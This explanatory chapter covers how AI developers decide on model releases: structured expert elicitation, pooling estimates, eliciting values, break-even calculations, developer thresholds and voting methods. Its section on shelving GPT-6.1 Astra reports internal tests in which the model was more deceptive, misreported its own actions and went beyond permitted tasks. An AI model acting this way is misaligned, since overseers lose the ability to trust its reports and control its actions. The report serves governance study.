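When no test can measure a danger, the developer may have to rely on specialists' estimates. Specialists make mistakes, and an open meeting can add to them if everyone defers to the most senior person. In structured elicitation, the organisers reduce such problems by deciding in advance what to ask and when the experts will see one another's answers.

In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, experts privately answer the same questions and give their reasons. A coordinator then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. The coordinator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are over.

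Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and other people's anonymous comments. If organisations and governments carried on as before, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, its estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. The organisers deliberately kept the description of these precautions short, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

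The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some people nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track completed the survey. Each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own field, which might be the risks that concern them most. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for far larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths, so comparing them with the panel's estimates doesn't show the size of any bias.

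*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as the Delphi panel, which could save the coordinator time. It cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. Even if such a panel estimates the chance of an attack well, it can't consent to the risk on the maintainers' behalf.

### The IDEA protocol

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a modified Delphi method developed because the Australian government needed better decisions on biosecurity. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. A varied group of experts first investigates the questions, and each expert gives a private estimate. After seeing one another's estimates, they discuss the evidence and any differences in how they understood the questions.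 Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the results mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and weak arguments.

For the probability of a single event, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. This order makes them consider evidence in both directions before they become attached to a number. For a quantity, such as the days maintainers need to repair a flaw, experts also say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. If an expert claims 80% confidence on ten similar questions, about eight of the ranges should contain the right answer. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background material until after the first estimates, because experts can anchor on the numbers in it, even irrelevant ones.

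*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) adapts the protocol to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Experts estimated how an AI model's performance on test tasks would change the factors that determine the risk of an attack. One risk model, for ransomware attacks, had ten factors and five tasks per test, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a rationale. To avoid tiring people, Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. At that rate, the ransomware questions would take each expert about three days, unless several panels shared them.

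This work needs planning well before a release. Hemming and colleagues report that preparation takes two weeks to four months, and that one group then needs two to six weeks to answer at most 20 to 30 questions.

IDEA is also designed only for factual questions. The laboratory can use it to estimate how often attackers would succeed, but it shouldn't average five security specialists' opinions on whether the maintainers should accept the risk, then report the result as an expert finding.

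### Weighting experts by performance

Some people on a panel usually judge uncertainty better than others. Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses test questions to identify them. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that analysts ask target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For the coding model, a calibration question might be "Of the 200 most serious flaws published last year, how many did attackers exploit within a month?"

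For every question, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first value, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The range between the first and third should therefore contain the truth nine times out of ten. If an expert's stated probabilities are right, three or more of ten true answers will fall outside the ranges by bad luck about 7% of the time. The chance of four or more misses is about 1%, and the chance of five or more is 0.2%.

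The analysts use a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an answer of "between 0 and 100%" is always right but useless. The analysts multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give zero weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off. Accuracy scores vary far more than narrowness scores, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. Finally, the analysts check whether the weighted combination answers the calibration questions better than an equal-weight average.

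Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts' judgments by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. These are good reasons not to rely on credentials alone, although one of the reviewers invented the method, and a fair comparison has to include questions that weren't used to set the weights.

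Calibration is also harder for a new danger. An expert who knows how criminals exploited last year's flaws may not know what they would do with a tool that no criminal has had before. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, and an attacker's choice of target is an example of such behaviour.

### Five estimates of one danger

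Suppose the laboratory asks five security experts to estimate the chance that publishing the coding model's weights would, within a year, cause serious harm that would not otherwise have happened. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The combined estimate depends on how the laboratory pools these answers. The last column shows what it would be if the most worried expert had said 90% instead.

| Pooling method | Combined estimate | With 90% instead of 20% |
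|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The mean adds the five probabilities and divides by five. It is appropriate if each expert is equally likely to be the one who understands the situation correctly. The worried expert's estimate contributes 4 of the 4.7 percentage points. If there is a one-in-five chance that this expert is right, the laboratory has good reason to be concerned, though giving one person so much influence may seem unfair to the other four.

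The median is the middle answer. Using it assumes that an extreme estimate is more likely to be a misunderstanding or a mistake than an insight. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses medians to summarise the first round of estimates for this reason. But the median would be the same even if the expert with the highest estimate knew for certain that an attack was planned.

To pool the odds, the laboratory first divides each probability by the probability that the event won't happen. A probability of 20% becomes 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The laboratory then multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root, which gives about 0.0121, and converts this back to a probability of 1.2%. This method measures changes by their ratio, so moving from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as moving from 1% to 10%. It suits experts who express small probabilities carefully. But an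 expert who answers exactly 0% forces the combined estimate to zero, whatever the others say.

All three methods give the experts equal influence. If the experts were instead weighted by their accuracy on calibration questions, and only those who answered 1% and 20% received any weight (0.7 and 0.3), the weighted mean of their best guesses would be 6.7%. This simplifies Cooke's method, which combines each expert's full range of uncertainty, but it shows that weighting by performance doesn't always reduce an outlier's influence.

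If the laboratory would withhold the weights whenever the chance of serious harm exceeded 2%, it would release them if it used the median estimate and withhold them if it used the mean. It should therefore choose between the two before seeing the answers. It should also ask the expert who gave the highest estimate to explain it. Perhaps that person counted an afternoon's disruption at one company as serious harm, in which case a clearer question would bring the estimates together. Or perhaps the other four all relied on the same reassuring report, so their agreement amounts to one piece of evidence. If the experts still disagree after discussing it, the people deciding should see all five estimates along with the combined one.

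### Finding out what people value

Stakeholders then have to say how much the possible outcomes matter to them. The simplest method is to ask for ratings. For example, a maintainer might score "preventing attacks" and "avoiding extra reports" from 1 to 5. Ratings are quick, but people can rate everything as very important, and two people who care equally about an outcome may give it different scores.

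A ranking forces people to choose, but it doesn't show how strongly they prefer one item to the next. A maintainer who ranks preventing attacks above avoiding reports might consider them almost equally important or might not care about the reports at all. Asking people to choose between risks can also give different results from asking them to rate each one. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24 risks, but it came twentieth on the severity scale. This may be partly because the experts picked from all the risks but rated severity only in their own fields. They may also have cared about something that the severity scale left out.

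Both methods have a subtler flaw, which is that they don't specify how many attacks "preventing attacks" means. Preventing one attack a year may matter less than avoiding ten hours of extra work a week, while preventing fifty would matter far more. Swing weighting deals with this by stating the worst and best realistic result for each concern. The maintainer imagines every concern at its worst, chooses which one to improve first, and gives that improvement 100 points. The maintainer then scores the other improvements relative to that one, and the laboratory divides each score by the total to get its weight.

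| Improvement | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks fall from 6 a year to 1 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Extra work falls from 10 hours a week to 2 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Researchers able to study the weights rise from 0 to 200 | 10 | 0.06 |

If better safeguards meant that attacks could fall only from 2 to 1, the maintainer might weight that improvement at 30 points instead of 100, even though their values had not changed. Swing weighting takes longer than a rating and is harder to explain, so it suits a workshop with 15 maintainers better than an online survey of thousands. The ranges also depend on factual estimates, which specialists should supply first.

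Willingness-to-pay questions ask how much money someone would give up for an improvement. The answers are easy to compare with costs, but they depend on how much money people have, so a company would probably outbid a volunteer even if the volunteer cared more. The answers can also barely change with quantity. In a study by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), people offered on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Supporters of such surveys argue that better-designed questions reduce the problem, but a laboratory that got similar answers for one attack and for a hundred should not use them to put a price on each attack.

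Asking what people would pay for something also assumes that they have no right to it. In experiments that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990, people who had just received a mug typically wanted about $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay about $3. A laboratory could ask the maintainers what they would pay to keep the weights private, or what compensation they would accept for publication. The second question would probably produce larger figures, and asking it assumes that the maintainers are entitled to the safety they have now. Choosing between the questions is therefore a value judgement, which the laboratory should justify openly.

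Wording can reverse a preference even when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a certain result and a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same result was described as 400 people dying. Later replications found a smaller effect in the same direction. The laboratory could truthfully say that the coding model exploited 13 of 50 flaws or that it failed to exploit 37, but it would do better to say both.

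People may have no settled preference before someone asks. Friedman and colleagues note that one person's values can conflict and that the balance between them can change over time. Few maintainers will have weighed researchers' access against their own free time. Long briefings don't necessarily help people decide. Dinan and colleagues cite research that found medium-length privacy notices informed people best.

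The laboratory can check how stable the answers are by asking in two ways, ideally a week or more apart. For example, a maintainer might give preventing attacks twice as many points as avoiding extra work, then reject a release option that prevents several attacks but adds a few hours of work a week. The laboratory can show the maintainer both answers and ask which is closer to what they mean. If the maintainer can't say, the laboratory should record that too. It shouldn't average the two answers or quietly keep the one it prefers.

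## Balancing expected benefits against risks

Once a laboratory has estimated what a release could do and judged how much that matters, it has to combine the two. One way is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $5, so buying such tickets for $10 loses money on average. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define risk in a similar way, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but expected value also includes benefits.

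### A break-even for the coding model

Suppose the laboratory with the coding model could either publish the weights now or offer hosted access for six months and then publish them if it finds no danger. The model is dangerous if publishing its weights would, within a year, cause serious harm that would not otherwise have happened. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous. The laboratory assigns 100 points to the benefit of publishing a safe model's weights immediately and scores everything else relative to that.

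| Option | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights now | 100 | −1,200 |
| Hosted access first | 85 | −60 |

Waiting costs 15 points if the model is safe, because researchers get the weights six months late. If the model is dangerous, the laboratory finds out during the trial and keeps the weights private, but some users will already have misused the hosted version, hence the −60. The expected values are:

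Open weights now: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,200 × p = 100 − 1,300p

Hosted access first: 85 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 85 − 145p

The two options are equal when 15 = 1,155p, which makes p about 1.3%. Waiting is better if p is higher. A quicker way to get the same figure is to compare the two cases directly. Waiting loses 15 points in the safe case and gains 1,140 in the dangerous one, so the threshold is 15 divided by the sum of the two.

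Opening the weights now has a positive expected value until p reaches 7.7%. If p were 5%, the benefits of immediate release would outweigh the risks, but it would still be worse than offering hosted access first by about 43 points. An option therefore has to be better than the alternatives, as well as having benefits that outweigh its risks. If never releasing the model is worth 0, offering hosted access first is better than never releasing it until p passes 59%.

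### Why waiting has value

A laboratory that offers hosted access to a model can release the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are released. Waiting therefore keeps both options available while the laboratory learns more, a benefit economists call option value. This benefit depends on the laboratory learning something that could change its decision, so a trial has no option value if it can't detect the danger or if the laboratory intends to ignore the results.

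A hosted trial could easily miss a danger, because its users can't retrain the model or remove its filters. If it misses half the time, the expected value of the dangerous case is −630, the average of −60 and −1,200. The break-even probability of danger then doubles to 2.6%, because the trial gives up the same benefit when the model is safe but prevents only half as much harm when it is dangerous.

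| Assumption | Open now: safe, dangerous | Hosted first: safe, dangerous | Waiting is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100, −1,200 | 85, −60 | 1.3% |
| Harms count three times as much | 100, −3,600 | 85, −180 | 0.44% |
| The trial misses half of dangers | 100, −1,200 | 85, −630 | 2.6% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 100, −1,200 | 70, −60 | 2.6% |

The same arithmetic can help the laboratory decide when to stop waiting. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 4.7%, the mean of its five security experts' answers, and runs a trial that misses half of dangers. If the trial finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 2.4%. A second trial with the same costs and miss rate would be worth running only if the estimate were above 2.6%, so the laboratory should publish. But it would need to be sure that a second trial would be no better than the first. Past staged releases give developers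 some evidence about what such trials reveal.

### Which disagreements more evidence could settle

The chance that the model is dangerous and the share of dangers a trial would miss are questions of fact, while the weight given to harms is a value judgement. The 15 points for delay involve both, since they depend on how many researchers would be held up and how much their work matters.

Suppose a researcher and a maintainer both accept the experts' median estimate of 1%. The researcher uses the original figures and wants to publish now, because 1% is below 1.3%. The maintainer counts harms three times as heavily and wants to wait, because 1% is above 0.44%. Since they disagree only about how heavily to count harms, another month of testing would lead them to the same decision only if it moved their shared estimate below 0.44% or above 1.3%.

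Two engineers who both use the original figures, but estimate the danger at 1% and 4.7%, also disagree about publishing. In their case, a longer test with retraining is what they need. If everybody accepted 4.7%, the argument between the researcher and the maintainer would no longer matter for this decision, because 4.7% is above every break-even in the table. The point values are too rough to settle the decision, so the calculation is probably most useful for varying them to see which disputes are worth the time.

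If p is 1%, the median of the experts' estimates, waiting gives up about 3 points, but if p is 4.7%, their mean, publishing now gives up about 39 points. A laboratory that can't decide which figure to use therefore has a reason to wait, even though the median alone favours publishing.

### Benefits that are hard to measure

The laboratory can test how many flaws the coding model exploits, but not what 200 researchers would discover by studying the weights. People also tend to describe the benefits of a release in general terms. In August 2026, OpenAI said of Astra that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. That benefit is real, but the same ability creates the risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the model found two previously unknown flaws during testing and chained them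 together. OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers, which an attacker would not have done.

This makes it hard to tell whether delay is even safer. If defenders wait six months for a tool that attackers can get elsewhere, security flaws stay unfixed for longer and the delay does harm. The coding laboratory largely avoids this problem because maintainers could use the hosted version throughout the trial. Its delay mainly harms people who need the weights themselves. A laboratory that withheld the model altogether would have to count the harm from delay as much more than 15 points.

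When nobody can measure a benefit, the laboratory can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. At a 4.7% chance of danger, opening now is better only if the six-month delay would reduce the benefit of the release by more than 56 points, which is over half. The researchers may not know exactly how much benefit would be lost, but they can probably say whether it would be that much. At a 1% chance, the threshold is 11.5 points, and they may well disagree about whether the loss would exceed it.

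Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain whether, and why, its benefits justify the catastrophic risks it has identified. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic does this in a Risk Report published every three to six months. The policy doesn't prescribe a unit for benefits or a way to calculate them. In some cases the benefits include Anthropic's own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. This could be a large benefit, but outsiders can hardly check it, and Anthropic, which makes the estimate, has a commercial interest in staying in business.

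A developer also loses money and competitive position when it delays a release. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. A developer is entitled to consider its own losses, but should list them separately from the benefits to users so that stakeholders can tell whose loss they are being asked to prevent.

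### When one group gains and another loses

When points are added up, a researcher's gain can offset a maintainer's loss. Suppose the 100 points for immediately opening a safe model consist of 60 for developers and researchers, 45 for general users and −5 for maintainers, who have more reports to handle. If the model is dangerous, maintainers bear 1,000 of the 1,200 points of harm and the other two groups bear 100 each. Starting with hosted access gives the three groups, in the same order, 48, 41 and −4 points if the model is safe, and −5, −5 and −50 if it is dangerous. With p at 1%, the expected values are as follows.

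| Group | Open weights now | Hosted access first |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | 58 | 47 |
| General users | 44 | 41 |
| Maintainers | −15 | −4 |
| Total | 87 | 84 |

Opening the model now scores three points higher overall than waiting, but the maintainers, who lose under both plans, lose 11 points more. The groups that gain could compensate the maintainers and still come out ahead, but that helps the maintainers only if someone actually pays them. For example, the laboratory could fund staff to handle the extra reports and subtract the cost from the benefits. Money may not make up for a successful attack on a hospital that relies on the maintainers' software, and the table leaves out the hospital's patients.

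The laboratory could instead give more weight to losses than to gains when the losses fall on people who get nothing out of the release, or refuse any option that leaves a group worse off by more than a fixed amount. A limit of 10 points would rule out opening now. Each of these rules reflects a different view of fairness, and the laboratory can't use the total in the bottom row to choose between them.

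### Thresholds in developers' policies

A pure risk threshold bars any release that exceeds it, whatever the benefits. The coding laboratory already has one, the limit of 15 exploited flaws it agreed with the maintainers. The model exploited 13, so the threshold allows publication, but weighing benefits against risks at the experts' mean estimate favors waiting. Conversely, at 16 flaws the threshold would bar publication even if the benefits were enormous.

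Developers' published thresholds are seldom this strict. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Both levels set conditions that a model can meet.

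OpenAI's threshold delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra and changed its conditions, but did not prevent it. In August 2026 OpenAI told the US government that it would delay the release over the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI then judged that Astra had reached the Critical level, but began releasing it in September. By then, OpenAI said, it had isolated the model more strictly, begun monitoring everything it did, including its written reasoning, and made it much harder to trick into unsafe answers.

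Whether that was right depends on what counts as sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, ailabwatch complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so it may address this complaint.

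The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar structure. The 2025 code covers systemic risks, meaning risks that threaten society widely, for example by harming public health or security. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and commit to proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable, so developers still write many of the criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the code and Californian law, includes a step for determining whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It has tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

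Calling a risk acceptable is partly a moral judgement. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the AI Act, neither safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral part of that judgement alone, and that it should draw on what society as a whole finds acceptable. In older industries, an engineer can often look up an approved limit in a technical standard. No such limit exists for the newest AI models, so someone has to ask people what risks they find acceptable.

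### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The model was meant to do complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

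The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that it was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. This benefit was closely related to the danger, because a model that persists with a hard task may also persist when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment (how far a model acts as people intend) involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

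OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after weighing benefits against risks or because the model fell short of a minimum safety standard. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't identify them. OpenAI gave no passing score and no estimate of what users would lose. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), attributes the decision to needing more time to meet the company's safety standards and accepts that its requirements slow releases. This sounds more like applying a minimum standard than weighing benefits against risks.

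OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after it crossed the Critical level for cyber capability, one of the capability levels that get most of the attention, but held back its successor for overstepping instructions and misreporting its work. The decision to hold it back is good evidence that a developer will give up a planned launch over safety. It is weaker evidence of how much a developer will sacrifice, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within two months of the planned date. People affected by the release couldn't have predicted the decision from the published levels.

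### When competitors go ahead

A rival's release can change the balance without making anybody safer. Suppose another company publishes a model as dangerous as the coding model could be, so that opening the coding model's weights would add only a tenth as much harm. The value of the dangerous case becomes −120 if the laboratory opens the weights immediately and −6 if it offers hosted access first, and the break-even probability rises from 1.3% to nearly 12%. The experts' mean estimate of 4.7% is below the new break-even, so the laboratory should open the weights immediately. The same reasoning about marginal risk applies to every developer in turn.

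OpenAI introduced an exception of this kind in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model it judged to pose a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

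The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But if only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, not necessarily a delay. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

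Another reason for the change, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict threshold can therefore make a developer's risk assessments less honest.

One worry is that every company will justify releasing a risky model by citing its competitors' conduct. Anthropic has tried to limit this by setting conditions on its own use of the argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead, it must publish the comparison, describe the benefits and report what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to say when a model poses a significant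 absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. These rules would expose weak reasoning but wouldn't reduce the risk to the people who bear it.

Shared thresholds would address the problem more directly, since a careful developer would lose less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. People Matters describes a proposal OpenAI made around the start of December 2026 that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring the levels partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal has no force unless competitors accept it.

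### The case for each approach

The best argument for thresholds is that developers set them before they know what they will lose by keeping to them. When a company weighs benefits against risks and wants to launch, it can adjust its estimates until the balance supports a launch. If the danger is 2%, the coding laboratory should wait, but raising the estimated loss from delay from 15 points to 24 would reverse that conclusion, and nobody could prove that 24 was wrong. Raising an agreed limit of 15 flaws to 20 after seeing the results would be much more obvious.

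Thresholds also protect people when the total benefit to others would outweigh the harm to them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) calls thresholds one of the only barriers to releasing truly dangerous models, and argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set them because everybody bears the risk. It notes that makers of food and medicines aren't the sole judges of their products' safety. It also recommends a safety margin for what tests miss. Google did something similar in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off an early-warning alert in cyber tests without reaching the critical level. If the coding laboratory had set an alert at 12 flaws, the score of 13 would have led it to run a longer test with a retrained model.

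However, a threshold does not account for what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It treats a model that could secure thousands of programs the same as a frivolous one, and it gives no guidance below the line, where most releases fall. Setting the threshold also requires balancing, since whoever chose 15 flaws rather than 5 had to consider what researchers would lose at 5. Balancing explicitly at least lets a maintainer see and challenge the assumptions about those losses.

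Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the decision. A threshold suits severe, irreversible harms to people who never agreed to them, because errors there are the hardest to correct and an interested party's estimate of the benefits deserves the least trust. Balancing is suited to choosing among the options the threshold permits. For the coding model, the threshold permits open weights, but balancing benefits against risks at the experts' mean estimate favours hosted access first. If the model had exploited 16 flaws, the laboratory would have had to rule out open weights, and could then have compared hosted access for everyone with access for vetted users only.

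## Combining judgements that conflict

Pooling specialists' estimates of a probability may bring a laboratory closer to the true figure. When people disagree about whether to publish a model's weights, there may be no correct answer, but the laboratory still has to make one decision, and that decision can depend on how it combines their judgements.

Suppose the laboratory with the coding model asks its 100 stakeholders to rate four options from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (ideal). To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group gives the same ratings.

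| Option | 45 developers and researchers | 40 general users | 15 maintainers | First choices | Average | Lowest group rating | People rating it 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 10 | 4 | 0 | 45 | 6.1 | 0 | 15% |
| Public hosted access | 7 | 8 | 1 | 40 | 6.5 | 1 | 15% |
| Vetted access | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4.55 | 3 | 0% |
| Holding back | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2.15 | 1 | 45% |

### One set of ratings, three winners

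In plurality voting, each person names a favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Open weights win with 45 votes. But the other 55 people all prefer both public hosted access and vetted access to open weights. Plurality voting doesn't capture this because it counts only first choices. If the laboratory dropped the two least popular options and held a run-off, the maintainers would reluctantly switch to hosted access, which would win by 55 to 45.

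Hosted access also has the highest average rating, 6.5 against 6.1 for open weights. Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, but it assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Because ratings can't go below 0, a maintainer who expects months of attacks and one who expects a bad week could both give 0. As with adding up benefit points, mild satisfaction among many people can outweigh serious harm to a few.

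A laboratory that wanted to protect the worst-off group would choose the option whose lowest group rating is highest. This would be vetted access, which no group rates below 3. The philosopher John Rawls defended a related principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though for the basic institutions of a society and not for single decisions. The rule ignores group size, so one maintainer would have as much influence as 15. It also depends on how the laboratory draws the groups. If the laboratory counted the maintainers and general users as a single group of 55, that group's average rating for hosted access would be about 6.1, and the rule would select hosted access.

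### Value dams and flows

The value dams and flows method narrows down a list of design options in two steps. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows).

Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and two colleagues introduced the method in a 2007 study of CodeCOOP, a shared store of code and know-how at a large software company. They used it to turn data on employees' views into decisions about which features to build, according to the University of Washington course notes *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*. The system had to balance privacy and anonymity against reputation and accountability. For example, an employee might want credit for a good answer without wanting a manager to see every basic question they ask. The researchers applied the method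 to company policy as well as the software. Friedman and colleagues add that they designed the features and management's performance incentives together, so that people would adopt the system. A laboratory could likewise apply dams to the conditions of a release, such as how long it keeps users' requests.

A dam can also remove one feature and leave the rest. Researchers studying phone technology for monitoring teenagers interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. The participants worried much more about a phone reporting a teenager's mood than the teenager's location. The researchers used dams to work out when the phone should not collect certain data or pass it to parents.

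The heart-implant study has the fullest published numbers. Some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators accept wireless commands, which a stranger could misuse, but hospital staff need quick access in an emergency. For *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues showed patients mock-ups of eight security systems and asked which they liked, disliked and would choose. They reported on 13 patients, 11 of whom gave usable answers to these questions.

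No system was popular with most of the 11 patients. Three liked a device that hospital staff would hold against the patient's body to gain access, and nobody disliked it. Five liked a wristband that would block unauthorised commands and call for help in a cardiac emergency, but three disliked it. Two liked a password tattooed in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, and three disliked it.

If the researchers had removed every system that more than 10% disliked, only the hospital device would have remained. They instead looked for a set of systems that would suit different patients. They started with the hospital device and added the wristband, and seven of the 11 patients liked at least one of the two. They then added the tattoo, despite its poor ratings, because the two patients who liked it liked neither of the others, which brought the total to nine. The remaining two patients liked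 none of the eight systems.

Offering several options works for implants because each patient can choose one and is unaffected by the others. Even so, Denning and colleagues caution that having several systems could slow medical staff down and make their work harder, which can endanger patients. With a model release, the people who object often can't opt out. The maintainers would face attacks from a downloadable model whether or not they used it. A laboratory can still offer different forms of hosted access to different people, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but publishing the weights would undo the restrictions on all of them.

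The method also counts objections without judging the reasons for them. One heart patient, who was Jewish, associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps, and another associated tattoos with drunks, but each counts as one dislike. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) repeats an objection to value-sensitive design in general that Manders-Huits (2010) raised in *What Values in Design?*: asking stakeholders for their values doesn't separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits and others recommend using the method with an explicit ethical theory. This would help a laboratory give more weight to a maintainer's fear of an attack on a hospital than to a researcher's complaint that application forms are tedious, though someone would have to choose the theory.

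### Where to set the threshold, and whom to count

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues say that researchers have used a threshold of around 7 to 10%. They call this a heuristic and the choice of a suitable threshold an open research question. The difference between 7% and 10% matters in a small study. Each of the 11 heart patients is about 9% of the group, so a single objector could remove an option at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

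For the coding model, the laboratory treats a rating of 0 or 1 as a strong objection and sets the threshold at 10%. The maintainers' objections rule out open weights and hosted access, and the developers' objections rule out holding back. Only vetted access remains, although 85 of the 100 people rate it 5 or lower. At a threshold of 20%, the maintainers' objections no longer rule out any option. Hosted access then wins, since 85 people rate it 7 or higher, compared with 45 for open weights and 15 for vetted access.

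The definition of a strong objection matters just as much. If only a rating of 0 counted, the maintainers' rating of 1 would not rule out hosted access, which would then win at the 10% threshold too. A laboratory could therefore reach either result from the same answers.

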